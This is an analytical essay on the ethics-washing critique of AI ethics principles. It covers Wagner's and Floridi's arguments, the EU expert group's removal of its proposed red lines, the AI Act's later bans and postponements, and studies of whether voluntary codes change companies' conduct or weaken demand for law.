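# The ethics-washing critique: AI ethics principles as an escape from regulation

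## What the critique claims, and whether ethics and law are rivals

Ethics washing is the use of ethics guidelines, boards or pledges to look responsible without accepting real constraint, often to avoid or delay binding law. The term spread in the late 2010s, when technology companies and governments began to publish ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The ethics-washing critique holds that these voluntary commitments let companies delay or escape regulation. Wagner (2018) made this argument in a book chapter, *Ethics as an escape from regulation*. A year later, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, accused the group of ethics washing.

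Ben Green, the editor of the journal special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), cites a survey of 36 prominent AI principles documents in which the yearly number rose from two in 2014 to 16 in 2018. Green links this increase to a series of scandals. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from millions of Facebook users, Google was helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage, and an algorithm used in criminal courts had wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. Microsoft, Google and IBM published AI principles, and several firms set up ethics boards. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body for best practice. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019 but withdrew it about a week later, after 2,556 of its workers had signed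 a petition against one of the members.

Much of the argument depends on how such documents differ from law. Self-regulation means rules that companies write, apply and police themselves, such as Google's AI principles. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and pledges that set expectations but that no court can enforce. Governments and international bodies write a good deal of it. Binding law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consists of rules that a court or regulator can enforce with penalties. All three can include the same sentence, such as one saying that an AI system must treat people fairly, but they differ in who may complain and what happens after a complaint.

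### Wagner's argument

Wagner writes that nearly all policy makers agree "something must be done" about technology, but few can say what. Ethics therefore comes to look like a concrete policy option, and a softer one than legislation. Used this way, he writes, ethics "is the new 'industry self-regulation'". He grants that many people who work on the ethics of technology think carefully about it, but he objects to how companies and politicians use the word.

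The corporate example is DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On a conference panel, a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted and blamed the British government for a scandal over the transfer of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. (*Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation*, DataEthics' short summary of the paper, identifies the event as the 2018 Conference on World Affairs.) Wagner takes the remark as a sign that a company can call itself ethical while declining responsibility for breaking the law.

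The legal record complicates this example. In the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the UK's data protection regulator found against the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, which had supplied patient records for a trial of a system to detect acute kidney injury without adequately telling the patients. IAPP's *UK ICO rules NHS AI deal violates data protection law* reports that an independent review cleared DeepMind itself because the company was only a "processor" of the data, not its "controller", the party that decides what the data is for. So the speaker had some legal ground for pointing at a public body. The case shows an ethics team failing to address a legal question, but it is not evidence that ethics kept the law away, because the law applied throughout. The regulator asked only that the trust sign an undertaking to change its practices.

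Wagner finds a similar pattern in public policy, where an ethical framework that promises to go beyond the law also offers an opportunity to ignore it, and where the fashion for ethics has grown alongside resistance to regulation of any kind. His examples come from internet governance. The Internet Governance Forum lets people discuss rules but has no means of carrying them out. Microsoft proposed an international agency to identify who was behind cyberattacks and gave states a minor role in it, while a RAND Corporation proposal for such a body left states out entirely.

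The weightier case is the European Commission's. In 2018 the Commission said that it would base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and build on the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) by its ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. Wagner asks why not simply call for the Charter's implementation. The Charter is law that people can invoke in court, whereas guidelines based on the same rights give them no legal recourse. He calls the result "potential fundamental rights", because they would become actual rights only if the Commission carried out its threat of stricter regulation, and it had not specified when it would do so or what the legislation would look like. He concludes that companies would probably have to violate the rights often and publicly before the Commission acted,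 which would give anyone who wanted the rights in law a reason to break them. The advisers' principles also differed from the Charter in content. They included sustainability, which he considers unrelated to fundamental rights, and left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights.

One answer to his question is that the Charter mainly binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law, so a call to implement it would have placed few direct duties on the companies that build AI. Guidelines could at least address those companies. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies also hoped its principles could "guide reflection on binding law", and did not offer them as a replacement for legislation. But the Charter's limited reach is an argument for a new statute, which the Commission had left vague.

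Wagner does not conclude that ethics should go. Law and ethics "exist in parallel", in his words, and both can influence conduct for the better, above all in the design of technology. To tell serious ("thick") approaches from "thin" ones he gives six minimum criteria:

- Everyone with a stake takes part, early and regularly.
- Independent outsiders can oversee the work, though not necessarily in public.
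- The organisation is open about how and why it takes its decisions.
- It keeps to a stable list of standards and can justify choosing these values and rights over others.
- Its ethics does not replace fundamental rights or human rights.
- It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

He finds that DeepMind and the Commission's guidelines both fall short of these criteria, while the GDPR comes fairly close to meeting them. However, the six criteria require oversight but not penalties, so a company could meet them all, break its commitments, and suffer only some damage to its reputation.

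### Washing, shopping and lobbying

Wagner took both terms in his subtitle from others. In a footnote, he credits "ethics washing" to the internet law scholar Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, and he takes "ethics shopping" from the European Group on Ethics. But Delacroix and Wagner (2021), in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, cite a 2016 report by the firm Castlebridge that had already used "ethics washing" about Facebook. Vică, Voinea and Uszkai (2021), in *The emperor is naked*, are therefore mistaken in crediting its first use to Metzinger in 2019, though they are right that it was modelled on "greenwashing", a company's pretence of environmental virtue.

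The vocabulary was imprecise until the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, defined five separate malpractices. Floridi wrote as an insider, with a seat on the Commission's expert group and on Google's council, which lasted a week. He defines one malpractice, ethics shopping, as choosing from the many available principles those that fit what one already does. More than 70 sets of recommendations on AI had appeared in two years. A firm that documents its models well but gathers data without consent might adopt a code that emphasizes transparency over privacy.

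Floridi uses the term "bluewashing" for what most writers call ethics washing: misleading claims or superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is. An advisory board with no power over products would be an example. Ethics lobbying is the use of ethics to delay, revise, replace or avoid "good and necessary" legislation or its enforcement. A trade association would be doing this if it cited its members' new code of conduct when asking a parliament to drop a bill. Floridi also describes ethics dumping (exporting research to countries with laxer rules, then importing the results) and ethics shirking (doing less work on ethics wherever the expected return is lower), but these have little to do with using ethics principles to escape regulation.

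A company can engage in ethics washing when no legislation is pending, and it can use a code it fully follows to lobby against legislation. The "escape" in Wagner's title is closest to lobbying, whatever word he uses for it, and this affects what a critic has to prove. Ethics lobbying means holding off "good and necessary" legislation, so the critic has to show that the law was worth having. Floridi thinks self-regulation is valuable where no law exists yet, where a law needs interpreting, or where something is legal but still ought not to be done. He also says it cannot replace the law, and his remedy for ethics lobbying is good legislation, effectively enforced, together with public exposure.

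### Four premises

Taken apart, the critique comes to four claims:

- Control: companies write, dominate or select the ethical rules that apply to them.
- No constraint: these rules do not change what companies do, because nothing follows from a breach.
- Displacement: voluntary rules delay, weaken or prevent binding law.
- Remedy: binding law is what is needed, and ethics cannot stand in for it.

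The critique can still hold if the control premise is partly wrong, since a public body can write toothless rules too. The Commission's guidelines, as Wagner describes the plan for them, are an example. But the critique needs the other three premises. If voluntary rules do restrain companies, they are more than a façade. If they don't displace regulation, they are at worst a waste of effort. And if the remedy premise is false, delaying legislation does no harm.

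The claim that ethics displaces law can be about intent or effect. The claim about intent is that companies use ethics to stall regulation, and memos and lobbying records could provide evidence for or against this. The claim about effect is that ethics crowds out law whatever anyone intends, and testing it requires asking what legislators would have done otherwise. Wagner (2018) mainly makes the claim about effect. He describes politicians who are "unable or unwilling" to regulate and choose ethics as the softer option, which could happen without any corporate plot. His evidence is thin, though. The ethics debate and the resistance to regulation developed at the same time, but that doesn't show that ethics displaced law, because politicians who were never going to legislate may simply have wanted something to announce.

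By 2021 the accusation had become sharper. Delacroix and Wagner describe powerful corporations moving quickly into areas that regulators are still assessing, and they call the true purpose of ethics boards and guidelines "political, not ethical". They base this claim about intent on the companies' interests, without evidence from internal company documents.

### The charge of ethics bashing

Philosophers have attacked the remedy premise more directly than the others. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that companies use ethics to improve their reputations, but objects to how critics have come to view ethics. She uses "ethics bashing" to mean the habit of trivialising moral philosophy by reducing it to boards and self-governance schemes. She traces this habit to three confusions: critics mistake ethics for a communications strategy that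 covers up bad behaviour, treat it as an alternative to political representation and social organising, and dismiss it as ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical methods. In the longer 2021 version, she adds that critics also wrongly set ethics against law.

Bietti's example is Paul Nemitz, who had asked which challenges of AI society can leave to ethics and which need rules that are "enforceable and based on democratic process". She sees legal positivism in his question, the view that law is a matter of social fact, separate from morality. She answers with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that nobody can interpret or apply law without taking moral positions, which would mean that even lawyers who scorn ethics practise it unknowingly in their work.

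This may well be right as philosophy of law, but Nemitz does not need legal positivism. Even if every judge reasons morally, a judgment still binds the losing party in a way that a guideline does not. The remedy premise depends on the distinction between rules with a sanction and rules without one, which holds whichever theory of law is true. Bietti reaches a similar conclusion. She writes that morality, properly understood, "requires effective laws and robust external checks" on machine learning systems. On her account, we learn through moral argument that self-regulation is not enough.

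Bietti's own case against corporate ethics is among the more careful ones. She accepts that self-regulation is sometimes welcome, for instance where a public agency would be ineffective. Her doubts concern who sets the limits. Microsoft's AI ethics board does not disclose the reasons for its decisions, and IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not because of its internal ethics process. Bietti also argues that good faith does not solve the problem. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that rules on disputed posts, may handle those posts fairly and still draw attention away from the algorithms that decide what users see, while shielding the company from courts and legislators. This displacement by effect is plausible, but she presents it as likely, not as something she has measured.

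The charge of ethics bashing mostly does not apply to Wagner. He had written before Bietti's paper that law and ethics run in parallel, and he ends by complaining that rights, technology and ethics itself all suffer when people treat ethics as a substitute for regulation. His text does not support the stronger claim that ethical work on AI is worthless or always a front.

Vică and colleagues argue that critics who speak of ethics washing treat the avoidance of state regulation as bad in itself and leave open whether governments would do any better. They prefer to speak of "moral diplomacy", in which states, international organisations and companies all use moral language to advance economic and political interests. Their case study is a UNESCO meeting in April 2021 to negotiate a draft recommendation on the ethics of AI, which one of the three attended as an expert. Member states had submitted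 almost 1,000 pages of comments on the draft's 141 articles. Many of the delegates were diplomats or human rights lawyers with national positions to defend. They had to proceed by consensus, and they spent nearly a whole day on a single article about trade-offs between values. Vică and colleagues report that delegates blocked or backed positions for political reasons, rather than looking for the best argument as in the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's model of ideal deliberation.

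"Moral diplomacy" is a better name than "washing" for a document that states negotiate, and it may also suit the Commission's guidelines better. The idea is weaker as an objection to the remedy premise. As Vică and colleagues point out, the UNESCO recommendation was non-binding, so they observed governments negotiating soft law. Parliaments pass statutes by majority, whereas a consensus rule lets any delegation hold up a text in a way that a parliamentary minority cannot.

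Salomé Viljoen, a contributor to *Technology Ethics in Action*, raises a harder objection. Viljoen argues that industry can capture law just as it captures ethics, and that those who call for law wrongly assume technology's harms come from its absence, when law already shapes the industry and legitimizes how it produces. The Royal Free affair offers modest support for this argument, since the result was mild even though a statute was in force and the regulator was willing to rule. The objection challenges the view that passing a law solves the problem, but not the narrower claim that ethics cannot do the law's work.

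### Ethics with law behind it

Delacroix and Wagner reject the idea that ethics and regulation compete, and try to describe how the two could work together. They see ethics as the open question of how we should live, and argue that it should be regulation's "critical best friend", a way to question the limits that both law and technology impose.

Their model is British medicine, where the partnership took decades and began badly. Under the Bolam test, set by a 1957 court case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if the judge disagrees. Critics thought the courts were handing ethical questions over to the profession, and people now have much the same worry about AI companies. According to the account Delacroix and Wagner draw from the legal scholar Jonathan Montgomery, the profession's own regulation then changed. Until 1995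 the General Medical Council's guidance mostly listed the misbehaviour for which a doctor could lose registration. After that it set out what good practice is. Lay people also gained a role, for instance on the tribunals that review whether a psychiatric patient's detention is still justified.

Computing has nothing comparable. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading professional body, violations are inconsistent with membership, but Delacroix and Wagner cannot tell from the ACM's rules whether it would expel anyone. They want professional bodies, rather than companies or the Commission, to write the ethical standards, with real sanctions for members who break them, something the six criteria of 2018 lacked.

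Quebec offered a test of the idea in June 2019 with Bill 29, which would have brought much of computing under the licensing rules for engineers. The engineers' associations welcomed it, but a coalition that included Microsoft and the AI company Element AI lobbied against it and proposed certification for "critical software" instead. Delacroix and Wagner think the opponents were partly right, since the bill copied requirements from engineering and could have covered almost any computing system. Delacroix and Wagner would start with a short list of high-risk uses, such as data-driven political campaigning, and extend it slowly.

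Delacroix and Wagner do not dwell on a limit of the comparison with medicine. A doctor decides how to treat a patient, but a company usually decides whether to release an AI system, and a professional code applies only to the individuals who work there. Medical ethics also has force because the law allows only registered doctors to practise. A doctor removed from the register must stop, whereas a programmer expelled from the ACM could keep working. Delacroix and Wagner accept the general point, writing that reliance on professional bodies "both presupposes and reinforces the call for robust top-down regulation".

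## The EU expert group: Metzinger's charge and the law that followed

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines and a set of policy and investment recommendations, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019). Companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines. The recommendations, which the group wrote second, would advise the Commission on legislation.

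The case tests both the control premise and the displacement premise. Companies held many of the expert group's seats, so we can examine how far they controlled the guidelines. We can also examine whether the guidelines delayed the AI law that the EU later passed.

### Who wrote the guidelines

The group had 52 members. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta count 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 with the trade associations, which is half the group. They also count four experts in ethics and ten organisations that work on consumer protection and civil rights. Slides that Metzinger showed at the European Parliament in March 2019 list 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Those figures add up to 52 without a separate category for trade associations, so some of the "civil society" seats probably belonged to lobbyists.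 In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the lawyer Molavi Vasse'i (2019) says that fewer than ten members represented consumers or human rights.

Some companies were represented in more than one way. The software firm SAP had an employee in the group, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. SAP also had the support of Digitaleurope, a Brussels trade association that also represents Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated the group and noted that it included no academic expert on data protection.

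Half the seats is not a majority, but according to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, the members were to aim for consensus on each chapter. Under a consensus rule, a large bloc can get a sentence removed even if it could never get one added, and that is enough for a company that mainly wants to avoid prohibitions.

### How the red lines left the text

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting red lines, uses of AI that are ruled out whatever their benefits. After several workshops, they proposed four: autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI.

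An early draft leaked. It had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a note by Freshfields, a law firm that took part in the group's workshops. The draft that the group (AI HLEG) published on 18 December 2018 has the same four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI". In a note at the top, the group admits that its members could not agree how far these areas raise concerns, and asks the public for its views.

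The content had softened along with the heading. The December draft asks for a transparent scoring procedure and, ideally, a chance to opt out. It says that automatic face identification without a clear legal basis raises "strong concerns". It supports a European Parliament resolution that called for a common legal position on autonomous weapons, but adds that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. It keeps something like a rule only for hidden AI, saying that a human must always know whether they are dealing with a machine. Elsewhere the draft still said flatly that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", but the final guidelines dropped that sentence from the matching paragraph.

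By April 2019 the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" had gone from the document. In their place, Klöver and Fanta found "concerns" and "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. "There are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document," Metzinger told them. This slightly overstates the change, because the final guidelines do say that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. But they don't name any application that this rules out, so developers could not learn from them which applications not to build.

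Metzinger says that the industry members pressed for the deletion, and Pachl says that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, got "red lines" removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, so the account comes from two members who lost the argument. The successive drafts confirm that the text became weaker, but they don't show who asked for which change. Industry was also not united, since Bergmann, who helped draw the red lines, worked for a company himself.

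A second deletion fits the control premise less well. The December draft had a passage on long-term risks, including artificial consciousness and AI that repeatedly improves itself. It argued that these outcomes might be very unlikely but could do enough harm to justify research into them. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. It was reduced to a footnote saying that some members took these risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Scholars disagreed openly about such risks at the time, and the footnote seems to reflect that disagreement, though a critic could point to Floridi's industry tie through his short-lived seat on Google's ethics council. If the report is right, two academics used the same veto as the companies, and industry control explains only one of the two losses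 that Metzinger complained about most.

### Metzinger's article

The group presented its final text on 8 April 2019, after more than 500 comments on the draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Metzinger responded at once with an article in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In the extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also wrote that he was "not proud" of the compromise, but that it was the best in the world on its subject and that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

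In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) quotes Metzinger praising the guidelines' legal anchoring in European values as "excellent". Haggstrom had worked with him on passages that did not make it into the final version. Metzinger thought that version had lost the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

Metzinger's charge of ethics washing rests on his claim that "industry organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". His slides for the European Parliament define ethics washing in the same way. The December draft had already denied this purpose, stating that the guidelines were "not intended as a substitute to any form of policymaking or regulation" and did not aim to deter it either. Such a disclaimer is easy to make, so it is weak evidence, but it shows that the group's members knew of the worry.

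Metzinger also attacked the phrase "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy government with robust AI will do wrong more effectively. The guidelines partly answer this by defining trustworthy AI as lawful and ethical as well as robust, which covers what people do with a system. In 2019 Metzinger called the phrase a story for developing future markets, but in the Forschung & Lehre interview *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he recommended ethically trustworthy technology as the selling point that could put Europe ahead again.

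Industry read the guidelines differently. On the day they came out, the German internet association eco (2019) welcomed them, called for companies, policy makers and civil society to work out ethical norms together, and declared that self-regulation works. Its example was its own complaints office, which deals with unwanted and illegal internet content. This is an odd example because the office is backed by criminal law when the content is illegal. Still, the statement suggests why a company might like the guidelines, which recommended a good deal of care but ruled nothing out.

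### Company money in university ethics

Metzinger wanted universities to take over the debate, so their funding was a problem for him. In early 2019 the Technical University of Munich accepted $7.5 million from Facebook to found a centre for AI ethics. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports that he told university leaders that nobody believed the gift was sincere and that it had greatly damaged the university's reputation. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook, and that the outcome is what counts for ethics, whatever a company's motives.

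Molavi Vasse’i mentions larger sums: at least £17 million from Google to Oxford University, and up to $10 million each that Amazon and the US National Science Foundation would give to a programme on fairness in AI. She calls the trend a "buy-out" of research. These figures show how much companies paid but provide little evidence of what the money changed, and Lütge's point about outcomes is fair but limited.

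Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues suggest in *When There's no Fun in Funding* that funders may influence research through the choice of topics, so that researchers ask how to use self-driving cars accountably and no longer ask whether we need them. Every paper in such a programme could be honest. A firm might also endow a chair because it expects a controversy, without telling the applicants. Since individual scholars may not see the problem, Herzog and colleagues think that universities, and researchers as a profession, should set the limits. But this kind of influence leaves few traces, which makes it hard to detect or confirm. Of the paper's two main cases, one is based on a real incident and the other is loosely based on other scholars' work.

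Metzinger had a stake in this argument too. He represented the European University Association in the group, and he wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics. The group also proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. Universities, like companies, therefore had something to gain from a greater focus on ethics, though this doesn't make Metzinger wrong about Facebook.

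### Did the guidelines delay the law?

The most direct evidence that work on ethics took time away from work on law comes from Klöver and Fanta. They report that in November 2018 the group interrupted its discussion of legislation because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. They add that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

The loss was small, however. The timetable in Metzinger's slides puts the recommendations back on the agenda for 18 and 19 March 2019, with further meetings in April, so the interruption lasted about five months. Freshfields had expected the recommendations in May, and the group published them on 26 June. They were only advice, and even with them the old Commission was in no position to carry a major AI bill through, because European elections fell in May 2019 and a new Commission took office that December. Metzinger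 himself wrote in April that only the incoming Commission could realistically draw red lines.

The recommendations were also firmer than the guidelines. The group, with the same company members, now proposed a ban on the mass-scale scoring of individuals. It advised against giving AI systems legal personality, which Molavi Vasse'i welcomed as a defence of accountability. It also warned against unnecessarily prescriptive rules, which is unsurprising given its membership. The German government's Data Ethics Commission made a similar move. Klöver and Fanta had listed it among the bodies that might serve as a substitute for regulation, but in October 2019 it called for a binding EU regulation with graded duties and a ban on the most dangerous systems.

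Molavi Vasse'i argues that the guidelines can displace law more subtly, by presenting existing legal duties, such as data protection and non-discrimination, as voluntary. A company might then treat those duties as optional. She also describes a public assembly in June 2019 where the Commission presented the guidelines and the panel on regulation was titled "50 shades of self-regulation". Most of the panellists criticised self-regulation, she writes, but the moderator, an expert group member who held a university chair named after Google, left this out of the public summary. The anecdote illustrates the mood in Brussels at the time, though EU legislation soon moved away from self-regulation.

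In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. In that period, on 19 February 2020, the Commission issued a White Paper for consultation instead. Two months later Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, responded in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They praised the plan to check high-risk AI systems before sale as the White Paper's strongest proposal. But they objected that it covered only high-risk sectors, which would let harmful products through in all the others. They also objected that the White Paper ignored autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 for talks on a ban.

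They complained most bitterly that the Commission had neither consulted the group on the White Paper nor waited for its final results, and that the members had read about it in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". This may well be a fair description of how the Commission treated them, but it is hard to reconcile with the displacement premise, because a Commission that was using an ethics group to delay legislation would have had every reason to wait for the group to finish.

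The bill followed on 21 April 2021, more than a year after von der Leyen's 100 days had run out. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission traced the bill's minimum requirements for high-risk systems to the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out. Human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, all among the group's seven requirements, became legal duties for high-risk systems in the Act that the EU adopted in 2024. Environmental well-being mostly stayed voluntary, and the Act encourages companies to adopt codes of conduct on it.

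So the guidelines did not prevent a law, and they supplied part of its content. The bill came two years after the guidelines, but we can't know whether they delayed it, because we don't know when it would have come if the Commission had never appointed the group. Officials might have started drafting in 2018. Or, without two years of preparatory work on what "oversight" or "robustness" should mean, they might have started later or written something vaguer.

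Metzinger's evidence about motive has a different weakness. In the *Forschung & Lehre* interview, he says that companies wanted only voluntary pledges, staged pseudo-debates to buy time, and openly threatened to leave Europe if it regulated them. The threats are good evidence that companies opposed regulation, but a company that makes them is lobbying openly and does not need ethics as a disguise. He also concedes that industry had one good argument, that strict standards in Europe would drive research to countries with lax ones.

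### The four red lines in the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. All four subjects that Metzinger and Bergmann had singled out came up again during the legislative process.

| Red line proposed for the guidelines | What the AI Act does | Result |
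|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Article 2 exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Left out |
| Citizen scoring | Article 5 bans scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | Banned, with conditions |
| Facial identification | Article 5 bans live remote identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding abduction victims, stopping a terrorist attack or locating suspects of serious crimes. Most other remote identification counts as high-risk | Partly banned, otherwise restricted |
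| AI that hides that it is AI | Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Systems that the law authorises for detecting crime are exempt | Disclosure required |

The Act went further on scoring than either the guidelines or the Commission's 2021 bill, which covered only public authorities. The final ban also applies to companies. A group working by consensus could not keep the sentence that governments should never score citizens systematically, but five years later a legislature passed a ban backed by fines. This supports the remedy premise. It also limits how far the control premise holds, because if companies were behind the sentence's removal in 2019, their success did not last.

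For Metzinger, the law fails most clearly on weapons. He told *Forschung & Lehre* that the bill dealt with the subject in a single sentence, which he attributed to the arms lobby. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act gives this as a reason for exempting weapons. Metzinger also recalls that some members of the expert group wanted to leave the matter to national governments. Lobbying may have played a part, but the exemption would probably have been there without it.

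Police who search recorded footage for faces fall under the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people, a prohibition that nobody had proposed in 2019. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's notice *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026).

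The postponement gives most high-risk systems another 16 months, roughly three times as long as the expert group's pause. The Commission said it was needed because the technical standards companies rely on for compliance were not ready. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, had asked the Commission directly for a two-year pause, citing competitiveness and legal uncertainty.

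## Whether voluntary principles change conduct or weaken demand for law

The AI Act followed voluntary guidelines, but one case doesn't show what effect such guidelines usually have. The evidence on whether voluntary principles change conduct comes from an experiment with software developers, comparisons of published guidelines, and the conduct of companies such as Google. The evidence on whether they weaken demand for law comes mostly from experiments about environmental rules, which test whether people want less law once companies have promised to behave better.

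### Developers and their code of ethics

The ACM says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects such decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas, seven of which came from posts on a programmers' forum, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

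The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that recognised an official test and cut pollution only during the test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code of ethics were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not have it. Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. Nineteen students mentioned it afterwards, and none of them would have written the software.

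This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Both groups heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the comparison measures only what the code adds to that message. The researchers also preferred dilemmas that had divided people in a pilot study, and a general code may not clearly resolve those. Of the earlier experiments they cite from other fields, six found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two found no effect. In the announcement from the researchers' university (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill still called it "an admirable thing" for the ACM to maintain a robust code.

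The experiment also concerns individuals' choices, whereas the ethics-washing critique is mainly about companies. If a developer refuses to write a piece of software, a colleague may write it instead.

### Guidelines without enforcement

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), a widely cited comparison of 22 AI guidelines, Thilo Hagendorff, an ethicist then at the University of Tübingen, relies on this experiment for evidence about behaviour. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, privacy and fairness each appeared in 82% of the documents, accountability in 77%, and transparency in 73%. Only one document addressed how to put its principles into technical practice, and in little detail.

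Hagendorff argues that ethics has no strong means of enforcement. Someone who breaks a guideline may get bad publicity or lose membership of a professional body, and he thinks this weakness is partly why ethics appeals to companies. In the preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), he adds that industry guidelines suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough and that no specific laws are necessary. This is the displacement premise. Comparing documents can show that guidelines lack sanctions, but not that they have no effect or that they persuaded any legislator.

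AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, reviewed more than 160 guidelines and found that only ten had practical enforcement mechanisms (Haas and Gießler, 2020, *In the realm of paper tigers*). The test was lenient, because the definitions in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) meant that a company's guideline could count as binding if an ethics board or ombudsperson had at least the power to question the company's decisions.

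The count is old. The inventory grew to 173 documents before AlgorithmWatch stopped accepting new ones in April 2024 because it had no money to maintain the database. The inventory also left out legislation, so a guideline whose content later became law would still count as unenforced.

AI ethics guidelines often lack practical instructions as well as sanctions. *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (2021) observes that they often tell developers what to achieve but not how, and cites an industry survey in which guidelines had no notable effect on practice. Checklists and software for detecting biased data are meant to fill this gap, but *Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) found little evidence that such tools make AI systems easier to govern. Flexible tools let developers choose whichever definition of fairness suits their product, and strict ones ignore differences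 between settings. Developers may also treat a tool as a test to pass once and then forget, which could leave them more complacent than before.

Three of the six researchers worked for Digital Catapult, a British organisation that offers start-ups a framework of this kind, so they had no obvious interest in criticising such tools. The researchers also defend principles against the charge of vagueness, arguing that nobody thinks a constitution useless because it doesn't say how to regulate medical appliances. The comparison supports principles only if someone writes the detailed rules, and a constitution has a legislature and courts to do that.

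This research mostly describes the first wave of AI ethics, from about 2018 to 2021. Most of the more recent work on conduct examines whether AI companies keep specific safety commitments.

### Google's council and its weapons promise

In 2019, Google set up an eight-member external AI council that was supposed to meet four times that year. Google employees petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council after about a week, before it had met, so we can't know whether its advice would have changed anything. But the council could only advise, and Google could end it with a blog post. The employees had more influence on the company than the council did, though they had no formal role in the matter.

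Google's promise on weapons lasted longer. In June 2018, after employees protested its work on military drone footage, the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google kept the right to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

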